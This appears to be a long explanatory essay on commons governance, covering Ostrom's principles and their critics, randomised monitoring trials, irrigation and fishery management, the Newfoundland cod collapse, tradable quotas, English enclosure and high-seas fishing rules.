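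Three coders read a text about a fishing village south of Mombasa, Kenya. Two rated the quality of the fish at the end of the period, but the third thought the text gave no information about it, and they settled on "not enough information". Ratajczyk and colleagues suspect that whoever argued more forcefully sometimes won such discussions. They also found success difficult to judge, because some texts described the people well but the resource badly, and most covered too short a time to show whether an arrangement would last.

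Rules that exist mainly on paper also make the principles harder to test. Three villages in Maharashtra, India, all had penalties that rose with the offence, but only one enforced them strictly, and only that one managed its forest well. A researcher coding the villages from a less detailed account would have recorded graduated sanctions in all three.

Arun Agrawal raised a more general problem in *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources* (2001). He compared three influential books on the commons, including Ostrom's, and estimated that more than 30 conditions matter. Thirty yes-or-no conditions can combine in over a billion ways. Even the eleven features that Baggio and colleagues used can combine in 2,048 ways, and they had 27 complete cases. Many of those combinations would never occur in practice, but there are still far too few cases to separate the effect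 of one condition from the effects of others that usually accompany it.

Agrawal also thought that the best-known lists left out too much about the resource itself and outside pressures. Markets are one such pressure, and they helped to crowd the beach at Mawelle with nets. Pranab Bardhan found less cooperation in irrigation communities with stronger links to towns and markets, and reef fisheries close to markets in Papua New Guinea were more likely to have lost their valuable species. If remote villages also tend to monitor use better, researchers who ignore markets will attribute some of the benefit of remoteness to monitoring. Cox and colleagues accept that the principles are incomplete in this way, but they think the evidence for them still stands.

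### Randomised trials in six countries

Choosing at random which communities get monitoring removes most of these problems, because communities with and without it should then be alike on average in their markets, leaders and the state of their forests. Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues coordinated such trials in six countries and published the combined results in 2021. They compared 400 communities that received monitoring with 347 that did not.

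| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with and without monitoring | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Village groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 and 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 and 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Village groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 and 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
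| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 and 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Indigenous communities' forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 and 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 and 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

Outside organisations, mostly charities, set up the monitoring. They began with community workshops, except in China. They then trained local people to observe the resource, paid them to report every month or quarter, and passed the findings on to other residents through leaflets or meetings. The trials lasted 12 to 15 months.

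In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter, according to Purohit. Across all six, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource or damage to it. Residents became somewhat more satisfied with the resource and knew more about its condition and who managed it. Monitoring reduced use most where overuse had been worst.

In one of the more striking results, published separately the same year, Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen estimated that communities in Peru whose patrols received satellite alerts lost 52% less tree cover in the first year than they would have otherwise, and 21% less in the second. The threat there came from outsiders, so the patrols were mainly guarding a boundary.

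Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, the researchers' term for people's disapproval of harmful behaviour and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attributed to differences in the two countries' existing institutions. People who took less over the year may therefore have done so more because they were being watched than because their attitudes had changed. If so, the benefit could end if the patrols stopped.

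The trials are the best evidence that monitoring causes some of the restraint found alongside it in case studies. The modest effect also suggests that monitoring alone explains only part of the gap between 76% and 14%, although the effect and the gap don't measure the same thing. Outsiders introduced and paid for a year of monitoring, and the shared programme added no new limits or fines, so this was a weak version of what the detectives of Hirano did. Because the workshops, training and reports were introduced together, the trials can't separate their effects.

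They provide no evidence about the other seven principles. A researcher could offer randomly chosen villages a place to meet and settle disputes, but it is harder to see how anyone could randomly assign government recognition or rules that users wrote for themselves.

Brazil was the exception on uptake, and monitoring there fell off during the year. The partner organisations had fewer people on the ground, and the sensors didn't work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to take up monitoring where coordination was difficult, either among leaders or among residents generally. Simply comparing Brazilian villages that monitored with those that didn't would therefore have introduced selection bias, because the monitoring group would have contained more villages that could already organise themselves.

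### What recent reviews add

Reviewers have since begun to ask whether programmes change anything, which is a harder question than whether good institutions and good forests occur together. *Citizen engagement in public services in low‐ and middle‐income countries* pools the few usable studies of community-based resource management. Household income or spending improved by 0.08 standard deviations in three studies, enough to move an average household from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Yields improved by 0.24 standard deviations in two studies, and payments towards managing the resource by 0.46 in two. All but one of the studies in this part of the review were at risk of bias, largely because of their design.

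A broader review by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2025) covers community land management and monitoring alongside land rights and protected areas. It includes effects on human well-being and value for money as well as on the environment.

*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a scoping review, concludes that its findings support Ostrom's principles and suggests why they work. For example, a clear boundary gives users a sense of belonging to a group and requires them to know one another, which makes it harder to cheat anonymously. These explanations are useful, but a scoping review can't remove the biases of the studies it maps.

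### Power and the people shut out

Other critics accept that the principles may predict which institutions last, but ask who loses out when they do. Critics object most to the principle of clear boundaries. Matthew Turner, who studied West African herders, wrote that rules of access there are often politically negotiable and that boundaries shift. In parts of the Sahel, neighbouring groups manage overlapping zones together and negotiate other access case by case. This makes economic sense where rain is patchy, as in the example of the divided meadow.

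Several of these critics, including Turner, say they want flexible boundaries, not open access. Eduardo Araral argues that Ostrom meant enforceable rights rather than lines on a map. On that reading, an agreement that lets a neighbouring group graze in a dry year is part of a clear boundary if both groups know the terms. This largely removes the disagreement for scholars, but not for officials, who find a fence easier to map than an agreement between herders.

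Sometimes people disagree about who the rightful users of a resource are. At Chilika Lake, on India's east coast, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began competing for the catch in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999, and four community members were shot. Telling the lake's users to define their membership clearly would not have resolved the conflict, because they were fighting over who had the right to fish there.

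Frances Cleaver questioned the emphasis on penalties. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, she found that people preferred to spend time reaching agreement over water, and that the village that managed its water best was also known for other joint work and cheerful public occasions. The four communities in Cox and colleagues' table that succeeded without graduated sanctions are consistent with this. Ostrom might have answered that neighbours who depend on one another in so many ways already have a lot to lose by cheating, even without a fine.

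A more serious objection concerns inequality within the community. Cleaver and others warn that powerful residents or officials can take over meetings that are in principle open to everyone. In 2001 the economist Bina Agarwal described how women in India and Nepal often had little say in the groups that ran community forests. When the groups closed a forest to let it recover, the women who gathered firewood had to travel further to find it.

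Ostrom's third principle is a partial reply, because it requires that most people affected by the rules can help to change them. A village whose women or landless families have no say in the rules may not meet it, even if they have a formal right to take part. Residents of Endabeg, in Tanzania, all belonged to the village assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing, but the assembly couldn't make effective decisions and the grazing land deteriorated. Still, the principle covers only "most" of the people affected, so a community can satisfy it and leave out a poor minority.

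Research on local institutions can also miss the wider politics that affect them. *Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources*, a systematic review covering sub-Saharan Africa, concentrates on local conditions because these affect users directly and users can often change them. This focus is sensible for advising a village, but it leaves out decisions made elsewhere, such as a minister selling a logging licence without consulting the village.

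Cox and colleagues note that the sharpest criticisms of the principles were theoretical and that the empirical studies were mostly favourable. But the tallies could not have recorded the harm that concerns critics, which is that some people lose access to the resource. Cox and colleagues measured success by long-term care of the environment. Baggio and colleagues added the absence of conflict among users, and their coders answered questions about whether the worst-off users had suffered, but people who have lost the right to use a forest are no longer users. A village that saved its trees by barring the landless from the forest could count as a success under either definition. To test the critics' claim, researchers would have to find the people who lost access.

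## Community rule compared with state control and private ownership

States and private owners also exclude people, and both have ruined resources they managed. Researchers have to compare communities with these alternatives on similar resources to judge what communities achieve. Irrigation allows the closest comparison because farmers and government agencies both run canals for much the same purpose, sometimes in neighbouring valleys.

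### Who runs the canal

Tang's *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (1989) used 47 case studies from around the world to compare farmer-run canals with canals run by government agencies. Tang and Ostrom's *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* then divided the agency-run systems by whether farmers had their own organisation for the local channels. An agency-run system did well if most farmers kept the water rules and the canals were in good repair. Ostrom later reported how many farmer-run systems did well.

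| System | Did well |
| --- | --- |
| Farmers run it | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| An agency runs it, but farmers organise the local channels | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| An agency runs all of it | 0 of 6 |

Overall, six of the 14 agency-run systems (43%) did well. But the systems in which an agency delivered the water and farmers shared it out did as well as those that farmers ran alone.

Most of the agencies got their money from the government rather than from the farmers, and their officials answered to superiors who lived far from the canal. The department that ran the Gondalpur channel in Pakistan received a fixed sum for every kilometre of large canal, regardless of how well the water reached the fields. Its official timetable did not account for the soil, so the farmers made an unofficial one that gave more time to sandy or high fields. On another channel, Dhabi Minor, each farmer had a fixed time slot,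 but a separate timetable set when water entered the channel, so a farmer's turn could come when the channel was dry.

An agency can also damage an organisation that already works. In Tanrwan, a village in Bihar, India, farmers repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled upstream to stop illegal diversions. In 1978 the agency set up an official society with a long list of model bylaws, told the farmers to line 3.1 kilometres of channel with bricks and introduced a rotation that didn't suit the land. The farmers wanted to let the earth settle before laying the bricks, which the agency took for a lack of cooperation. Someone later accused their leader of embezzlement, though nobody had kept records that could settle the matter, and the farmers cooperated less than before.

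Farmers also organise more readily where they need the canal, which may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of agency system. In the Kaset Samakee zone of one Thai irrigation project, the soil was porous and the project was the only source of water, so most farmers kept to the schedule and cleared the ditches. At Amphoe Choke Chai, in the same project, the rivers flooded the fields anyway, and few farmers joined the organisation the agency had set up.

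Ostrom (2002) describes a much larger set of cases from one country in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. In 1998, Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems in Nepal on the condition of their canals, the water that reached farmers and the size of the harvest. Farmer-run systems did better on all three, and who governed the system explained more of the differences than its size, terrain or number of farmers.

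Researchers later expanded the data to 231 irrigation systems, 48 of them run by agencies. Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* reports that 53% of the farmer-run systems reliably delivered enough water to the far end of the canal, compared with 11% of the agency-run ones. An adviser had worried that farmers were doing better only because their systems were smaller, so the researchers added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones, and the gap remained.

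Most of the agency-run systems had steel gates and concrete headworks, the structures that divert water from the river. Yet systems with permanent headworks performed worse than those with dams of mud, stone and wood. Ostrom argues that a temporary dam needs more labour every year than the farmers near it can supply, so they need help from the farmers at the far end, who can demand a fair share of the water in return. A concrete dam makes that labour unnecessary, so the farmers near it can water their own fields thoroughly before they let any water pass.

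Lining a canal with concrete had the opposite effect, because less water leaked away before it reached the far end. So modern engineering alone did not cause the harm. Regmi similarly blames many of the agency systems' problems on poorly designed rules, not poorly designed infrastructure. At Chiregad the government replaced five farmer-run systems with one modern system. *Revisiting the Commons* reports that the new system never consistently supplied more than two of the villages.

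These comparisons are observational. Agencies may take on rivers that farmers couldn't manage, and the data omit farmer-run systems that collapsed long ago. Difficult sites could account for some of the gap between agency-run and farmer-run systems, but they don't easily explain why concrete canals helped farmers at the far end while concrete dams hurt them.

### Parks and pastures

The results for forests give less support to any one kind of ownership. In 2006 Tanya Hayes compared 76 government-owned protected areas with 87 other forests, which had public, private or communal owners. Foresters who had just measured sample plots rated the density of each forest on a five-point scale. Hayes found no statistically significant difference in the ratings between the two groups.

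This shows that legal protection did not guarantee a denser forest, but it doesn't show that communities manage forests as well as states do, since some of the other 87 forests also belonged to governments. A density rating also gives little information about rare plants and animals. Governments often put parks on steep or remote land that nobody wants to clear, which can make protection look more effective than it is. Putting a park in a threatened forest may have the opposite effect.

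Kwaw Andam, Paul Ferraro and colleagues dealt with this problem in Costa Rica by comparing protected land with unprotected land that was similar in slope, soil and distance from roads. They estimated in 2008 that about a tenth of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection. Simpler methods, such as comparing forest inside and outside park borders, had overstated the effect by more than 65%.

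The dry grassland where Mongolia, China and Russia meet has been under all three kinds of control. Russia and China put herders into state collectives and settled them permanently, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let groups of herders keep moving between shared seasonal pastures. By the late 1990s, according to Ostrom and colleagues, about three-quarters of the pasture was degraded in the Russian part and more than a third in the Chinese part, but only a tenth in the Mongolian part.

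Part of the difference may come from how many animals each country kept, and settling herders in one place could damage grassland under any form of ownership. The Mongolian result also did not last. After herders left the collectives in the 1990s, they were free to build up private herds. These roughly doubled over the next two decades, and overgrazing became a serious problem. Moving with the seasons protects grass only if someone also limits the number of animals.

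### How Canada lost the northern cod

State control did not prevent the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador. In 1968, foreign trawlers took most of a record catch of about 800,000 tonnes. Canada extended its fishing waters to 200 nautical miles in 1977, which pushed out most of those trawlers, and its government then set an annual quota for the fleet.

The government meant the fleet to take about a fifth of the fishable cod each year, and by the mid-1980s the quota had risen to 266,000 tonnes. But there were fewer cod than its scientists thought, so the fleet was taking a much larger share. The scientists relied partly on the catches of offshore trawlers, which stayed high because the remaining cod crowded together and crews became better at finding them, as in the made-up fishery. Inshore fishers, who waited for cod to reach their traps and nets near the coast, had complained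 since the mid-1980s that fewer and smaller fish were arriving.

In 1989 the scientists lowered their estimate of the stock, and their advice implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. Ministers set it at 235,000 because the lower quota would have closed fish plants in towns with little other work. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Colder water may have worsened the collapse, but the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing caused it.

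The trawler companies had some good years under the high quotas, while the inshore fishers who had given the warning lost their living with everyone else. The inshore fishers had better information about the fish near the coast, but they could not have managed the fishery alone because they had no way of stopping trawlers from catching cod far out at sea. Only a government could do that, and Canada's relied on the wrong evidence and then couldn't face the consequences of cutting the catch. In 2024 Canada reopened a commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, after scientists had lowered the level below which they consider the stock critical.

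### Tradable shares of the catch

A limit on the total catch can protect fish without protecting the people who catch them. In the North Pacific halibut fishery, Ostrom and colleagues write, catch limits had preserved the stock for decades, but boats raced for a share of the total. By the early 1990s the season in much of Alaska lasted only a few days a year. Crews went out in dangerous weather, and the whole catch reached buyers at once. In 1995 the government gave boat owners quotas, which were tradable rights to a set share of the permitted harvest. Owners with a guaranteed share had no reason to race, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

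In 2017 Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that had adopted individual shares with similar ones that hadn't, and found that the shares slowed the race to fish, as they had for halibut.

It is less clear whether transferable quotas also protect fish stocks. In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined catches from 1950 to 2003 in 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had such quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its record high. By 2003 about 27% of the fisheries without transferable quotas had collapsed, roughly twice the share among those with them.

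Governments don't assign quotas to fisheries at random, and many of the fisheries with quotas were in countries with good scientists and coast guards, such as Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and his co-authors tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries and following each one over time. In 2019, Elisabeth Thuestad Isaksen and Andries Richter studied the problem again with data on more than 800 species. One of their methods relied on variation in quota use that should have been unrelated to the state of the fish. They too found that quotas made collapse less likely.

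Both analyses leave another difficulty unresolved. Quotas usually come with a limit on the total catch and better monitoring, so a fishery may recover because of the limit, whether or not anyone can trade shares in it. Timothy Essington's 2010 analysis of 15 North American programmes helps separate the two effects, because many of the fisheries he compared them with already had limits. Shares made little difference to the average size of the fish populations or the catch, but they reduced the amount of fish that crews threw back and made catches vary less from year to year. So the case for tradable shares is strong on safety and waste, and reasonable but less certain on the survival of the fish.

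The gains went mainly to the people who received the first quotas, which governments usually gave free to boat owners according to their past catches. Those owners could sell or lease their quotas, while crews and later arrivals had to pay for theirs. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen who had to pay quota holders for the right to fish. In New Zealand, Maori went to court over a quota system that ignored their fishing rights under an 1840 treaty with the British Crown. A settlement in 1992 gave them half of the country's largest fishing company and a fifth of the quota for any species added to the system later.

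### What enclosure did to English farming

England replaced common fields with private ones on a large scale, so historians can study the effects on both harvests and people. Between about 1750 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts dividing parishes' open fields and commons into private holdings. An act generally needed the consent of the owners of at least three-quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones.

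Robert Allen's work suggested that the parishes gained little output from enclosure. In 1982 he used surveys of farms from around 1770 and concluded that enclosure had raised rents mainly by transferring income from farmers to landowners. His *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) argued that much of the growth in yields in the south Midlands had happened on open fields before the great wave of enclosure.

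Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer reached a different conclusion about yields in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2022). Landowners chose which parishes to enclose, so comparing enclosed parishes with unenclosed ones could mislead if, for instance, landowners started where farming was poorest. To avoid this problem, Heldring and his co-authors used a feature of how Parliament handled the bills that affected a parish's chance of enclosure for reasons unrelated to its soil or farmers. They found that enclosure significantly raised crop yields and made land ownership more unequal.

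This is the best evidence so far that a stable, close-knit village could manage its land for centuries and still produce less than private owners would have. Villagers had not ruined the shared fields, but they needed wide agreement to change the crops, while an owner with a fenced farm could try something new without it.

Enclosure raised yields and landowners' rents, but many cottagers lost the grazing for a cow, whose milk could be worth a large part of a labourer's wages. People who had used the common by custom, without a legal right, often got no compensation. Allen disagrees with Heldring's team about how much extra grain enclosure produced, but both found that it widened the gap between rich and poor.

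### Where user rule runs into limits

Users have to agree before they can govern a shared resource themselves, and oil producers show how hard that can be. In *Governing a Groundwater Commons*, Gardner, Moore and Walker summarise a 1984 study by Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins of firms pumping from the same underground pool. The firms cooperated only when there were fewer than five of them. With 10 or 12, state law had to force them to cooperate. In East Texas, hundreds of firms were pumping, and they did not cooperate and apparently wasted the entire rent.

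Firms can increase the total revenue from an oil field by letting one of them pump the whole field and sharing what it earns, which oil producers call unitization. But they have to agree on the shares first, and CGO's *Contracting and the Commons*, a chapter from a research centre at Utah State University, explains why they often can't. Some parts of a field yield much more oil than others, and each firm knows far more about its own wells than about anyone else's. A firm with a good tract won't accept a share based on its rivals' guesses.

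On federal land in Wyoming, the government required an agreement before anyone explored for oil. No firm yet knew whether its tract was good, so few had a reason to resist. In Texas and Oklahoma, firms could put off an agreement until after drilling, when those with the best wells had the most to lose. Firms there also lobbied against regulation.

Groups much larger than five can also cooperate. Some of the Spanish irrigation communities had more than ten thousand members. Their farmers grew similar crops on small plots, could see the water and had much the same interest in sharing it, while the oil firms had unequal tracts and private information. Group size matters partly because larger groups tend to have more of these differences.

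The number of users also affects whether organising is worth the cost. In Ostrom's 2002 account, users will change their rules only if each person whose agreement is needed expects to gain more than it costs to devise the rules, adjust to them and enforce them. If those costs came to 5 cents a round for each user of the laboratory resource, eight users would pay them, because each would gain 24.5 cents a round from the best limit. A hundred users would not, because each would gain only about 3 cents, even though the larger group loses more in total without a limit.

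In an encyclopedia entry on the tragedy of the commons, Hardin discussed the Hutterites, Christian farming communities in North America that own almost everything together. He wrote that shame is enough to keep members working in a group of up to about 150 people, but in larger groups some begin to do too little and take too much. He concluded that an unmanaged commons cannot work on a large scale. A managed commons still can, because guards and written rules can keep people cooperating when shame is no longer enough, and a large system can be made up of small groups, as with the nine zanjeras that shared a dam in the Philippines.

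Some resources are hard to manage, whoever is in charge. Ostrom and colleagues note that the trees in a forest are fairly easy to count and divide up, but migrating fish are much harder to assess. If one village leaves such fish uncaught, the next village may catch them instead.

Rising prices can bring in buyers faster than people can make rules. From the 1970s, traders supplying Japan with sea urchins opened up one coast after another, and many of these fisheries collapsed within a few years. Fikret Berkes and colleagues called such traders "roving bandits" in 2006. The traders could move on to another coast, and many local communities had never needed to limit their catch.

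Outsiders who move in can also weaken existing rules. According to Ostrom and colleagues, newcomers may not know the rules or how the resource works, and the original users may then stop limiting their own use and compete for it too.

Great inequality among users can help or hinder community rule. A rich user who depends on the resource may pay for most of the organising, which helps everyone. But CGO notes that the most skilled fishers earn a good income even under open access, so they may oppose a rule that gives every boat the same share. If the group decides by majority, the winners may impose losses on everyone else. Ostrom adds that this is easier when an outside authority pays for enforcement. If the winners must pay for it themselves, they save money by choosing rules that the losers also find worthwhile.

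### The high seas in 2026

Nearly two-thirds of the ocean lies outside any country's waters, and international law allows ships from every country to fish there. States would have to agree on a catch limit, but like herders who have a contract and no court, they have no government above them to enforce it.

States have divided most of the job among regional organisations, whose members set quotas for tuna and other fish. Many of these organisations decide by consensus, so one member can block a lower quota, and countries that don't join aren't bound by the quotas. For 2007, the organisation responsible for Atlantic bluefin tuna set a quota of 29,500 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, about twice what its scientists advised. The scientists estimated that fleets caught about 61,000 tonnes.

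It also showed that states can do better. Under the threat of a ban on international trade in the fish, the members cut the quota by more than half and tightened inspections. The stock recovered enough for them to allow a catch of more than 40,000 tonnes a year by 2023. But the trade ban was a serious threat because bluefin tuna is unusually valuable and a few rich markets buy most of it. Other countries could not put as much pressure on the fleets that catch most other high-seas fish.

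The High Seas Treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, after 60 countries had ratified it. Its members can create marine reserves outside national waters by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote. A member that objects can opt out in some circumstances. The treaty doesn't set catch limits and must not undermine the regional organisations that still control fishing. A reserve that closes a fishing ground will therefore depend largely on the organisations that allow fishing there now.

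Governments also subsidise some of their fishing fleets. Enric Sala and colleagues estimated in 2018 that without subsidies, as much as 54% of the high-seas grounds then being fished would be unprofitable at the same rate of fishing. Subsidies therefore weaken the protection that distant fish get from the high cost of catching them. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in September 2025 bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for most fishing of overfished stocks and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional organisation regulates. It binds only the members that have accepted it, and it will lapse after four years unless members agree on broader rules or decide to keep it.

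It has become easier to monitor the fleets than to agree on rules for them. Satellites and ships' tracking signals let outsiders follow many boats across the open ocean, which village guards could not have done. But some crews switch their signals off, and when a boat is caught breaking a rule, enforcement is still mainly up to the country whose flag it flies.

### Why the three forms mix

In most modern economies, users rarely govern a resource without any government rules, as Ostrom pointed out in 2002. Agencies, in turn, depend on users to report what they see, and private owners depend on courts. Each form also has different strengths. Users tend to know local conditions, a state can keep out strangers and bind people who refuse to sign an agreement, and tradable rights let those who value the resource most buy a share from the others.

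Groundwater users near Pasadena, in California, combined community rule, state control and private ownership. They were pumping more from the Raymond Basin than rain put back, and in 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the other users. Nearly all of them settled by agreeing to cut their pumping in proportion. One company refused to sign, but the court made the agreement binding on it too. A purely voluntary contract would have left the company free to pump water that the others had saved. The court also appointed an official to read the meters, and the users paid most of the cost. Users could sell or lease their shares, but nobody owned the basin.

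Other western states used the law to change what each pumper could gain. Gardner and colleagues describe three approaches. Under the Texas rule, landowners may pump whatever they can reach. Twelve states protect those who started pumping first and often close a basin to newcomers. Nebraska and Oklahoma gave landowners shares of the water in proportion to the land they own above it. Shares end the race to own the water, but each user still has a reason to pump early, while the water table is high and lifting the water is cheap. Both protection for early pumpers and shares can be too weak to prevent overuse. For example, a closed basin may already have too many wells.

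The halibut fishery combines even more levels of control. A commission that Canada and the United States created by treaty in 1923 sets the total catch, and each government divides its own part. Boat owners hold tradable shares, and villages in western Alaska hold part of the American quota collectively. No single owner or village could prevent overfishing along the whole coast, and the commission doesn't have to decide which boat goes out on which day.

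Larger bodies can also help users govern themselves without taking over. They can measure a resource that users cannot see, provide a place to settle disputes and back up local penalties. In Japan, national law recognises the right of fishing cooperatives to manage coastal waters, so a cooperative can take an outsider to court. By contrast, the users of Port Lameron Harbour, in Nova Scotia, had to defend their zones against their own government.

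Arrangements that mix state, private and community control can combine their weaknesses as easily as their strengths. If a government sets a quota too high, every private share of it will be too large, and a village committee with legal backing can use the police against its poorest members. Farmers at Kottapalle, in India, dealt with an unreliable agency through their own organisation, which most officials did not know existed. It shared out water from a government canal and, when water was scarce, collected money to send its leaders to lobby officials for more. It also made sure that villages upstream didn't block the flow.
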